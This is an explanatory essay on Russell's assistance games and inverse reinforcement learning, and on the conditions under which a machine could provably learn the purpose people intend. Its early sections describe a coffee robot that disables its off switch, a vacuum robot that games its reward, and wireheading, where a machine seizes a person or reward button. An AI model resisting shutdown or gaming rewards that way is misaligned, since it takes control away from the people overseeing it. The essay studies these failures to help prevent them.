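# Machines That Learn Their Purpose: What a Proof of Convergence Would Require

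## The proposal: a purpose that is learned instead of fixed

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the term "provably beneficial AI" for a way of building machines that do what people want from them. AI developers usually give a machine an objective and let it find the best way to achieve it. Russell's machine starts out uncertain about its purpose, meaning what the people it serves want from it, and learns this from their behaviour while it works. The design is supposed to come with a mathematical proof that it turns out well for them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, gives the most ambitious statement of the aim, to "design machines that provably converge to the right purpose as they go along".

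### Wiener's warning and the coffee robot

The worry behind the proposal goes back to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that if we use a machine with which we "cannot efficiently interfere", we had better be quite sure that the purpose we give it is "the purpose which we really desire". His reason, which later authors usually omit when they quote the warning, was that the machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before it has finished. In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

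Wiener's difficulty is that people are slow. Russell adds another, which is that a machine may have reason to stop people from switching it off. His example, in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the record of an online argument among AI researchers, is a robot whose only reward comes from delivering coffee. Someone may switch the robot off on the way, with probability p, and the robot can prevent this by disabling the switch. If a delivered coffee is worth 1, the robot earns 1 − p on average if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables it. Disabling the switch earns more however small p is, even though no programmer gave the robot an instinct for survival. Russell's phrase for this, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", also appears in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

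This would do little harm if the objective were exactly right. But suppose the objective counts coffee and leaves out the other customers in the queue. Someone who sees the robot pushing customers aside will try to switch it off, and the robot has a reason to prevent that. Such small omissions are easy to make. For example, a vacuum robot rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

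Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, thought the coffee story was relevant only if designers were brilliant enough to build a superintelligent machine but foolish enough to leave out safeguards. He argued that they would put safeguard terms in the objective and add more when something went wrong. Tony Zador, LeCun's co-author on the article that started the argument, objected that a robot that attacks people takes a risk, because people fight back. This is a fair point, and the arithmetic can include it. If resisting carries a penalty c, the robot resists only when c is smaller than p, so the result depends on how easily the machine can get its way. LeCun's remedy seems weaker by the same arithmetic, since changing the objective threatens the coffee as much as the off switch does. Russell replied with the example of Facebook itself, which had maximised clicks and later dropped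 that objective. The example supports both sides, because capable engineers chose the wrong objective for a powerful system but also managed to replace it.

*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives two reasons why such mistakes become more serious as machines become more capable. People deploy more capable machines where more is at stake, and these machines are better at exploiting any gap between the stated objective and the intended one.

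### Rewards, policies and beliefs

A reward function assigns a number to each state or outcome according to how good it is. Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a person in a garden, for whom smelling a rose has positive reward (though not the hundredth time in a row) and pricking a finger has negative reward. The person tries to maximize the sum of these rewards over time.

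A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. A London driver's policy includes keeping to the left, and the reward function behind it rewards arriving soon and hitting nobody. In Paris the driver needs a new policy but can keep the same reward function. This is why researchers who want a machine to learn a task often try to have it learn the reward function.

The machine's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible purposes before it sees evidence, and its posterior is the set it holds afterwards. For example, a host thinks a guest is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and then sees the guest make tea one morning. If tea-lovers make tea nine mornings in ten and coffee-lovers two in ten, the posterior probability that the guest is a tea-lover is 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 82%. These two rates are the host's human model, an assumption about how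 people's choices depend on what they want. Different rates could give a different posterior from the same observation.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define inverse reinforcement learning as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, learning behaviour from rewards. For example, a household robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning can infer something about how much the owner values coffee.

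### Three principles and a game

Russell's proposal rests on three principles. They appeared in Russell's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016) and again, reworded, in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The later version, which Russell restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, comes to this:

1. The machine has a single objective, to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
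2. At the start, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

"Behaviour" is a wide term here. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, includes commands, requests and permissions, and also inaction, artifacts and social structures.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put the same ideas into mathematics under the name of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Most authors now call it an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a machine, and these parts:

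- a set of states s, each a description of how the world stands;
- two sets of actions, one for the person and one for the machine, with a rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) that gives the probability of each next state;
- a parameter θ, which encodes what the person wants and which only the person observes;
- one reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which is the payoff of both players.

Both players know the starting distribution over states and parameters, which serves as the machine's prior. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. At each step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The machine's policy may use the whole history of states and actions, but it has no access to θ.

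Russell says the person "knows" θ only in the sense that people act as if they knew their reward function. People can tell "cat" from "cut" by ear without being able to write down the acoustic rule, and in much the same way they can act on θ without being able to type it in.

In a small example of the game from the 2016 paper, a person and a machine make office supplies. A batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The machine's prior over θ is uniform, with an average of 1/2. At that average, 90 staples are worth 45 and the mixed batch is worth 50, so without evidence the machine would make the mixed batch. Suppose the person's policy is to make two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when it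 is higher. If the person makes two staples, the machine's posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. The mixed batch is still worth 50, but 90 staples are now worth 75, so the machine makes staples.

The example also shows how an assistance game differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the person acts as though nobody were watching. Suppose θ is 0.49. Left alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the machine would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9, and to one of each by making the mixed batch, worth 50. By making one of each, the person loses 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 from the machine's response. So people in an assistance game have a reason to teach, and a machine that treats their actions as plain demonstrations will misinterpret some of them.

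Researchers still work with this model. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the hidden θ and the common reward, but lets θ change from round to round and lets the machine observe the reward from each round.

### What is fixed and what is learned

Under the second principle, the machine still has a fixed aim. Its payoff is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) throughout, whatever θ may be, and only its estimate of θ changes. A robot that learns that its owner wants coffee should learn how to serve the owner, without coming to want coffee itself.

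This separates the proposal from letting a machine choose its own goals. Russell rejects that idea because the criteria for choosing would also be objectives, and somebody would have to get them right. The conventional machine is a special case of Russell's in which the prior puts all its probability on a single θ. Russell writes that uncertainty "in a way" sidesteps Wiener's problem, but it might be more accurate to say that uncertainty moves it. The designers no longer write down the purpose, but they still write down the prior and the human model, and they decide whose reward counts, which is hard when people's wants conflict or change. Wiener's advice to be quite sure applies to those choices too.

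### When uncertainty makes a difference

Uncertainty about reward changes what a machine does only if more evidence can still arrive. Suppose a machine must order coffee or tea for an office, and it gives probability 0.6 to the office preferring coffee. The right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. If the machine must order now and will never learn more, coffee is worth 6 on average and tea 4, so it orders coffee. A second machine with fixed, known rewards of 6 for coffee and 4 for tea also orders coffee.

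Suppose both machines can ask before ordering, and the office answers truthfully. The first machine will then get the order right every time, for a value of 10, so the answer is worth 4 to it. The answer is worth nothing to the second machine, because nothing anyone says can change its numbers.

Without further evidence, the machine picks the action a that maximises E[R(a; θ)], the reward averaged over its beliefs about θ, and that average is an ordinary fixed reward function. If the machine will receive evidence e before it acts, it can choose separately for each possible e, and its expected reward becomes E[max_a E[R(a; θ) | e]]. This is never smaller than the expected reward without the evidence, and it is larger when some possible e would change the choice. Weak evidence may not change it. If seeing a glance at the coffee jar would raise the machine's probability for coffee from 0.6 to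 0.64, and seeing no glance would lower it to 0.55, the machine orders coffee either way.

The same averaging works for long sequences of decisions, since expected total reward is linear in the reward function. Uncertainty about the objective therefore made no difference in the standard problems AI researchers studied. Russell suggests this as one reason they neglected it, even though they had worked on uncertainty about the world since the 1980s. It matters in an assistance game because people keep acting, and their actions give the machine information about the objective. Reaching for the off switch is one such action, so an uncertain machine can have a reason not to disable the switch. But a machine that can learn nothing more about the objective acts just like one whose objective is fixed.

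### Reward signals as evidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning already gives the learner information about reward, as a number after each step. A person could supply that number, but Russell sees two problems. People may be unable to score outcomes accurately. The theory also assumes that the number comes from outside the world in which the machine acts, whereas a person with a button is part of that world. A machine that maximises the numbers therefore does best by taking control of the person or the button and collecting the top score forever, a failure that researchers call wireheading.

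Russell proposes treating the number a person presses as evidence about reward, because the environment can give a machine only information about reward, not reward itself. Pressing "7" is then an action that gives evidence about θ. A machine whose payoff is the sum of the presses would gain by forcing the person to press "10", but a machine whose payoff is R at the true θ would gain nothing, because a forced "10" is equally likely under every θ and leaves the posterior equal to the prior. It would also spoil a useful source of information. Changing the person's tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy would not help the machine either, provided the objective refers to the person's original reward function.

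Russell says that this "clearly avoids the wireheading problem". It does so only if the machine's model of the human represents the forced press as forced. A machine that takes every "10" as sincere will count the ones it forced as evidence that it is doing well.

### What "provably" means

Every use of the word "provably" in this field depends on conditions like that one. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, so it gives no assurance about a machine or a person that does not meet them. Russell acknowledges this and promises designs that are provably beneficial in simple cases, under assumptions that are "reasonable (if not strictly true)". One result, for example, is that a machine solving an assistance game has non-negative value to the person, given certain assumptions about its prior.

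Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer the sentence about machines that "provably converge to the right purpose" only as a belief, in the last lines of their conclusion. The three theorems in their paper cover how to compute the best joint plan, how the machine should act once evidence stops arriving, and whether people do best to demonstrate a task as an expert would. None of them shows that the machine's estimate of θ converges to its true value.

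## What "converging to the intended purpose" can mean

The symbol θ* denotes the true value of θ, the purpose people actually intend. A claim that a machine converges to θ* could be about its beliefs, how well it acts, or the harm it does while still learning. Researchers have precise versions of each claim, some of which are much weaker than they sound.

### Four guarantees

In the definitions below, a policy's value is its expected total reward from the present onward, measured by θ*, with later rewards discounted.

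- Belief convergence: for any margin ε > 0, however small, the posterior probability that θ lies within ε of θ* tends to 1 as evidence accumulates.
- Behaviour convergence: the gap V* − V^π tends to 0. Here V^π is the value of the machine's policy π, and V* is the value of the best policy for someone in the machine's position who knows θ*.
- Small total loss: regret after T steps is the total reward that the best policy would have earned from the start, minus the total that the machine earned. Regret has to grow more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step tends to 0. A stricter form is a mistake bound, a number M such that the machine errs at most M times however long it runs.
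- A loss limit: with probability at least 1 − δ, the machine never causes a loss larger than c.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) calls behaviour convergence "strong asymptotic optimality". It also defines a weak form, in which only the average of the gap over time has to vanish. A machine that meets the weak form can go on making bad mistakes forever, as long as they take up a smaller and smaller share of its time. The paper proves that no deterministic policy achieves the strong form in every computable deterministic world, at least when the discounting is computable too. The learner in the paper sees its rewards but does not know how the world works, while the machine in an assistance game does not know what people want. The definitions suit both cases, but theorems about unknown worlds do not automatically carry over to unknown purposes.

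Suppose a machine has 1,000 candidate purposes, one of them true, and each implies a yes or no answer to every question about what the person would want. The machine answers each question with the majority answer among the remaining candidates. Each time it is wrong, it rules out at least half of them, so it can be wrong at most nine times. This limit is called a mistake bound. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) gives the formal definition, in which the bound must hold for every sequence of examples that some candidate fits perfectly. The computer scientist Nick Littlestone proved that the smallest achievable bound equals what is now called the Littlestone dimension. This is the length of the longest series of questions, each of which may depend on the earlier answers, such that every pattern of answers fits some candidate.

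If each mistake adds at most 1 to regret, a learner that makes at most M mistakes has regret of at most M, as *Online Set Learning from Precision and Recall Feedback* (2026) shows for a learner that proposes sets of items. If no candidate fits, the learner may never stop making mistakes. For this case, *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* (2013) compares the learner with the best-matching candidate.

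Regret therefore depends heavily on the benchmark it is measured against. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of policies for person and machine would have earned. If that pair would have earned 1 in every round, a pair that earns 0.64 in every round has no regret by this measure.

An average is also a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose a machine that runs for T rounds takes a 1/√T risk of catastrophe in each. Its average risk tends to 0 as T grows. But with 10,000 rounds the risk is 1% per round, and the chance of surviving them all is 0.99^10,000, which is practically zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore let the reward in each round be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply these rewards to get the chance of avoiding it in every round. They aim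 for the machine's overall chance to approach that of a mentor it can ask for help.

### How the guarantees come apart

Correct beliefs usually lead to good behaviour. Suppose the machine estimates every policy's value to within ε of the truth and picks the policy with the highest estimate. At worst, it has undervalued the best policy by ε and overvalued its own choice by ε, so its choice falls short of the best by at most 2ε.

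This argument needs an accurate estimate for every policy, including policies that lead to situations nobody has shown the machine. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) studies machines that learn from people's choices between options. The usual method picks the reward parameters that make the observed choices most probable. Its estimate converges to the true parameters only under a measure of error that gives little weight to options that are rare in the data. The resulting policy can fail badly. A pessimistic version, which lowers the estimated reward of rare options, gives a near-optimal policy.

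*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) describes a similar gap. A learned reward function can have low error on its data and still produce a policy with large regret, mainly because optimising the function takes the machine into situations unlike those in the data. The paper also proves that sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, which fits the 2ε argument.

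Good behaviour does not require correct beliefs at all. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a machine that faces the same task again and again. After one demonstration it can copy the person and act perfectly for ever, although infinitely many reward functions fit what it saw. A robot that has copied its owner's coffee routine in this way has no idea what to do when the coffee runs out. (Some of its ignorance is harmless. Adding the same constant to the reward of every state changes no decision in any task.)

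*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) shows the same pattern in a much more general setting. The agent picks a candidate world at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that world were the real one, then picks again. On average, its behaviour converges to the best possible. Its posterior settles on worlds that the agent cannot tell apart from the true one, but generally not on the true one itself.

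A machine can also learn θ* too late. Suppose a robot clearing out a cupboard shreds its owner's old letters and then learns θ* exactly from the owner's reaction. From then on, it acts as well as possible given that the letters are gone. But if the letters would have been worth 1 a day to the owner, regret grows by 1 every day forever. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that a machine stuck in a "hell" state of its own making counts as optimal by their definitions.

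Some definitions of regret have the same defect, as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. These definitions compare the machine with the best policy only in the states the machine reached, so the robot's regret would stop growing once the letters were gone. If regret is measured from the start, behaviour convergence leads to small regret only in a forgiving world. Leike and colleagues proved, under some conditions on the discounting, that it does so in recoverable worlds, where even a late switch to the best policy recovers most of the value.

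Small regret does not guarantee that a machine's behaviour settles. In an example from the same paper, a machine chooses between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0, and it chooses the option worth 0 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. After a million steps it has made 20 errors, an average loss of 0.00002 per step. But the errors never stop, and each time the machine's policy is worse than the best one by at least a fixed amount.

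Small regret also doesn't rule out a disaster. A system that loses 0.001 on each of a million patients has a regret of 1,000, and so does one that treats 999,999 patients perfectly and loses 1,000 on the last. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) make this point in *Unifying PAC and Regret* about drug treatment, where doctors would want to distinguish frequent minor side effects from rare severe complications.

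Finally, a machine can stay within a loss limit and still be completely useless. If doing nothing is safe, a machine that stays switched off meets any limit, but it learns nothing and falls further behind the best policy at every step.

### In the limit, or by a stated time

Belief convergence and behaviour convergence are both statements about the limit, so neither bounds how long convergence takes. A machine that acted badly for a thousand years and perfectly afterwards would satisfy the definition of behaviour convergence. Leike and colleagues give no rate for their agent, and they think finite guarantees are probably impossible in so general a setting without further assumptions. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that this is because the time an agent needs depends on the world it is in. A mistake bound doesn't limit the time either. The machine with 1,000 candidates may make its ninth and last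 mistake after fifty years, if the question that triggers it is rare.

A common quantitative guarantee is PAC ("probably approximately correct"). With probability at least 1 − δ, a PAC learner falls short of the best policy by more than ε in at most F episodes, where F is a stated function of ε, δ and the size of the problem. Dann and colleagues object that such a learner may fall short by ε/2 in every episode forever, and many PAC algorithms do stop learning once they are within ε. Their proposal, Uniform-PAC, bounds the number of episodes with a shortfall above ε, for every ε at once. They proved that this guarantee gives both convergence to the best policy and small regret, with high probability, and they found an algorithm that satisfies it. But the algorithm is for environments that have finitely many states and reset after each episode, so mistakes in one episode don't affect the state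 of the next. The bound also doesn't limit when the bad episodes occur, so some may still come late.

Some guarantees exclude each other. For choices between two options with unknown success rates, Dann and colleagues proved that no learner can both keep its expected regret growing more slowly than time in every problem and have a finite PAC bound for small ε. A learner that stops trying the apparently worse option after finitely many tries may have abandoned the better one, so to keep expected regret low in all cases it must keep trying both forever.

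### How fast beliefs can settle

With Bayesian learning, we can sometimes estimate how long convergence will take. Suppose a machine has two candidate purposes and starts with even odds between them. Under the first, which is the true one, the person picks tea over coffee with probability 0.8, and under the second with probability 0.4. The odds in favour of the true purpose double each time the person picks tea (0.8/0.4 = 2) and fall to a third of their previous value each time the person picks coffee (0.2/0.6 = 1/3).

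In natural logarithms, each choice of tea adds 0.693 to the log odds and each choice of coffee subtracts 1.099. The average change per choice is 0.8 × 0.693 − 0.2 × 1.099, or about 0.335. After 20 choices the log odds average 6.7, or odds of about 800 to 1. The most likely result, 16 teas and 4 coffees, gives odds of 2^16/3^4, or 809 to 1.

The person may pick coffee unusually often. If they pick tea 12 times or fewer out of 20, the odds favour the wrong purpose, which happens about 3% of the time. After 50 choices, the chance of such an error is below 1 in 1,000. A bad prior delays convergence but doesn't prevent it. If the machine starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the truth, it typically needs about 21 more choices to reach even odds. If it gives the truth a prior of exactly zero, it can never converge, because no number of choices can raise that prior.

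The figure of 0.335 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions. It measures how fast evidence distinguishes the true candidate from the false one. If the person picked tea with probability 0.8 under both purposes, the divergence would be zero and the odds would never change.

Joseph Doob proved the first general theorem of this kind in 1949. Miller (2018) sets out the conditions in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*. If the observations are independent draws from one probability distribution that depends on θ, and different values of θ give different distributions, then the posterior concentrates around the true value of θ, for all true values in some set to which the prior gives probability 1.

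That qualification matters because the exceptions can include the true value. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the example of a learner whose prior puts all its probability on θ = 0. The learner will never discover any other value, but the theorem still holds because the prior gives every other value probability zero. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) notes that Doob's theorem also doesn't specify the set of good values, so we can't check whether a particular θ* belongs to it. Miller replies that, with a well-chosen prior over finitely many parameters, the exceptions have zero volume. With infinitely many parameters, there can be a great many exceptions. A machine with a finite list of candidates avoids the problem, since any set with prior probability 1 must include every candidate whose prior probability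 is above zero.

Lorraine Schwartz's theorem of 1965 can settle the matter for a particular θ*. Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, states its two conditions:

- Some statistical test can, with enough data, tell θ* apart from all the candidates outside a small neighbourhood of it, with error rates that tend to 0.
- The prior gives positive probability to candidates whose predictions are as close as one likes to those of θ*, with closeness measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

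The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. Kleijn gives an example in which no prior meets the closeness condition, but the posterior still converges to the truth.

Both theorems, in these forms, assume independent draws from one fixed distribution. The tea drinker fits this assumption, but a person in an assistance game does not, because the person meets new situations and responds to what the machine has done. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives an example in which the observations are independent but come from different distributions, and a theorem like Doob's fails. Leike and colleagues allow observations to depend on the whole history and on the agent's own actions, but the guarantee is then weaker. The true candidate's posterior probability never shrinks to zero if its prior was above zero, but other candidates that predict the same evidence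 can keep their share of the probability.

### Seven premises

The argument that a machine will converge to the intended purpose can now be laid out as seven premises.

1. Behaviour reveals the purpose. Enough evidence of the kind the machine receives would single out θ*, in which case θ* is identifiable.
2. The machine reads behaviour correctly. Its human model gives the right probabilities for people's choices under each purpose. If the tea drinker really picked tea only 55% of the time, each choice would on average take 0.11 off the log odds, and the machine would grow ever surer of the wrong purpose.
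3. The truth is among the candidates. The prior gives positive probability to θ*, or to purposes as close to it as one likes.
4. The machine does not steer the evidence. Its actions may bring in more evidence, but they do not push the evidence towards a particular conclusion.
5. Early mistakes are survivable. Whatever the machine does before it has learned, most of the value is still available afterwards.
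6. There is one purpose to find. The people whom the machine serves share a single θ*, and it stays the same.
7. The machine built is the one analysed. It really does update its beliefs and choose its actions as the proof assumes.

The four guarantees depend on these premises to different degrees.

| Premise | Belief convergence | Behaviour convergence | Small total loss | Loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
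| Behaviour reveals the purpose | yes | partly | partly | no |
| The machine reads behaviour correctly | yes | partly | partly | partly |
| The truth is among the candidates | yes | partly | partly | partly |
| The machine does not steer the evidence | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Early mistakes are survivable | no | no | yes | yes, or a substitute |
| There is one purpose to find | yes | yes | partly | partly |
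| The machine built is the one analysed | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Belief convergence needs nearly all the premises. It doesn't require mistakes to be survivable, as the shredded letters show, unless a mistake also cuts off the evidence. The premise about steering has an exception too, since a machine that can tell when a press of the reward button was forced can discount it.

To behave well and keep its total loss small, the machine needs to know only what affects its decisions about θ*. A false candidate is good enough if it recommends the same actions as the true one. A machine that copies a competent person doesn't need a model of the human. Neither does a machine that observes the reward directly, as in the game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study. Their regret guarantee holds under changing preferences only if the whole sequence of changes is fixed before play begins. They proved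 that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist when preferences can react to earlier rounds.

A loss limit requires the least knowledge of θ* but the most protection against early mistakes. When some mistakes can't be repaired, Plaut and colleagues see prior knowledge of what is safe and outside help as two substitutes for survivability. Outside help requires further assumptions. In the 2024 paper on avoiding catastrophe, the machine must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the mentor's policy must stay fixed. However, a loss limit does not require people to agree on a single purpose. For example, a household that disagrees about tea and coffee can still agree that the robot must not burn the house down.

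## Whether behaviour can reveal the purpose

If two purposes lead to exactly the same behaviour, a machine cannot learn which of them is right, however long it watches. A single task always has many such purposes.

### One task fits infinitely many rewards

Suppose a robot watches its owner make coffee every morning. A reward of 1 for coffee explains this, but so does a reward of 2 or 1,000. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because making coffee is then as good as any other action. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lists both problems: a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, and rescaling a reward never changes which behaviour is best.

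Other false rewards move the credit from one step to another. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, construct them by assigning each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Along any path the additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on where the path starts, so the best policy stays the same. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment.

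For example, suppose the owner gets a reward of −0.6 for the effort of filling a cup, then 1 for drinking the coffee at the next step or 0 for pouring it away. With a discount factor of 0.9, filling the cup and drinking the coffee has a total value of −0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.3, so the owner makes coffee. If the full cup is given a potential of 1 and everything else 0, the reward for filling the cup becomes −0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.3, the reward for drinking becomes 1 − 1 = 0, and the reward for pouring away becomes 0 − 1 = −1. Someone with these rewards would also fill the cup and drink the coffee, but a robot that learned them would model its owner as enjoying filling cups and getting nothing from drinking.

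Real people don't do the same thing every time, and this variation gives the machine more information. Researchers often assume that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for varying their actions, measured by entropy and weighted by a number λ. Such a person picks better actions more often, so how often they pick each action shows how much better it is than the others. For example, a reward of zero no longer fits someone who makes coffee on nine mornings out of ten.

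Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards still fit. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result as a formula. Take any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward makes the observed policy π optimal and gives each state the value v(s):

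r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Since v is arbitrary, behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this limit to much more general state and action spaces. It also shows that behaviour places no constraint on the reward in situations that never arise.

An assistance game does not remove the problem by itself. As Amin and colleagues point out, the 2016 version has only one environment.

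### Differences that never change behaviour

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, and Amin and colleagues separate it from the rest by splitting the reward in two. The unknown part, θ*, covers what a person cares about in every task, such as health, money and the law. The known part, R, is specific to the task, and the person maximises θ* + R. When a self-driving car parks, R might reward it for getting into the space, while θ* includes not boxing in the neighbours.

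They call two candidates θ and θ′ behaviourally equivalent if θ + R and θ′ + R have the same optimal policies in every environment and for every R. For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove that this holds exactly when θ and θ′ differ by the same constant in every state. A constant adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal. For the converse, let R = −θ′. Then θ′ + R is zero in every state, so every policy is optimal. If the difference between θ and θ′ varies across states, θ + R is higher in some state j than in some state i. In an environment where an agent at i can either stay there or move to j for good, staying is optimal under θ′ + R but not under θ + R.

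Doubling θ can therefore change how a driver parks, although it made no difference in the coffee task. If courtesy counts for twice as much against a known reward for parking quickly, the driver will sometimes park differently. The known reward gives the machine a scale for measuring the unknown one.

The premise that behaviour reveals the purpose requires only that behaviour reveal θ* up to a constant, because a machine that knows this much can act perfectly in every task. A narrower use can require less. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a source of data as a function from rewards to observations. The source is ambiguous between rewards that give the same observations, but this ambiguity is harmless if those rewards all lead to the same outcome in the intended use. For example, the robot that thinks its owner enjoys filling cups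 will do no harm as long as it makes coffee for the same owner in the same kitchen. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) use this idea of ambiguity in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* to compare kinds of data, including demonstrations and people's comparisons between courses of action.

### Evidence from different environments

Suppose the robot meets a second person, who has the same tastes but is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5. Under the true reward, making coffee is worth −0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.1 to this person, who therefore won't make it. Under the false reward, it is worth 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3, so this person would make it. The robot can rule out the false reward after seeing this person choose not to make coffee once.

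Cao and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for people who choose noisily. The machine can recover the reward up to a constant if it sees people with the same reward act under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. With two discount factors, actions must also have sufficiently varied effects. The free part of the reward, v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′), depends on the discount factor and on the environment, so a false reward would have to fit both cases at once.

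Rolland and colleagues turned "sufficiently different" into a test a computer can run. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ contain the transition probabilities in the two environments, and they stack these pairs for all actions. The machine can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. Quite similar environments can also pass. Two versions of a grid of 100 squares passed when random steps replaced moves 20% of the time in one and 40% of the time in the other.

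But no number of people or environments can identify the reward if the world contains a variable that nobody's actions affect, such as the weather. The pleasure people take in sunshine adds the same amount to every policy, so it never shows in what they do. In one of the paper's experiments, the variable was a wind that pushed a walker around a grid. Watching four experts in different winds did not identify the reward, but the reward learned from them still produced the best policy in a wind the learner hadn't seen. The paper proves that rewards learned in two environments carry over to a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would not narrow down the reward any further.

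This kind of ambiguity is harmless only while the machine has no more control over the variable than people had. A machine that could change the weather would need to know how much people like sunshine, and it could not learn this from their behaviour in weather they couldn't change.

### When the machine can choose the tasks

Amin and colleagues define repeated inverse reinforcement learning as a problem in which a machine serves the same person in a long series of tasks. The machine knows R and how each environment works, but it must learn θ*. They assume that every entry of θ* lies between −1 and 1, and they fix the reward of one reference state at 0 to remove the harmless constant.

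If the machine may choose the tasks, it can find θ* by binary search. It sets up a world in which the person starts in a random state s and has two options: stay there forever, or move to the reference state and stay there forever. The reference state is worth 0, so the person stays if θ*(s) + R(s) is above 0 and leaves if it is below. By choosing R(s), the machine can test whether θ*(s) lies above or below any number it likes. If θ*(s) is 0.3, the search goes like this:

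| Demonstration | R(s) | The person | θ*(s) must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | stays | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | leaves | 0 and 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | stays | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375 | leaves | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 5 | −0.3125 | leaves | 0.25 and 0.3125 |
| 6 | −0.2813 | stays | 0.2813 and 0.3125 |
| 7 | −0.2969 | stays | 0.2969 and 0.3125 |

The interval starts with length 2, and each demonstration halves it. After k demonstrations, the midpoint is off by at most 1/2^k. Seven demonstrations guarantee an error below 0.01, since 1/2^7 is about 0.0078, while six guarantee only 0.0156. In general, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations. Each demonstration is a full policy, which shows what the person would do from every state, so the machine can search for all entries of θ* at once. The number of demonstrations needed therefore does not depend on the number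 of states.

This is a remarkably small number, but the power to set up any world is a strong assumption. A household robot can't put its owner in a burning house with a bonus of 0.5 to see whether the owner stays. It could ask about such cases, but then it would be relying on what people say they would do.

### When the world chooses the tasks

In the more realistic version, the machine does not choose its tasks, and the proof allows an adversary to choose them. The machine proposes a policy for each task. If the policy is worse than the optimal one by more than ε, the person counts a mistake and shows the machine the optimal policy. Otherwise the person does nothing.

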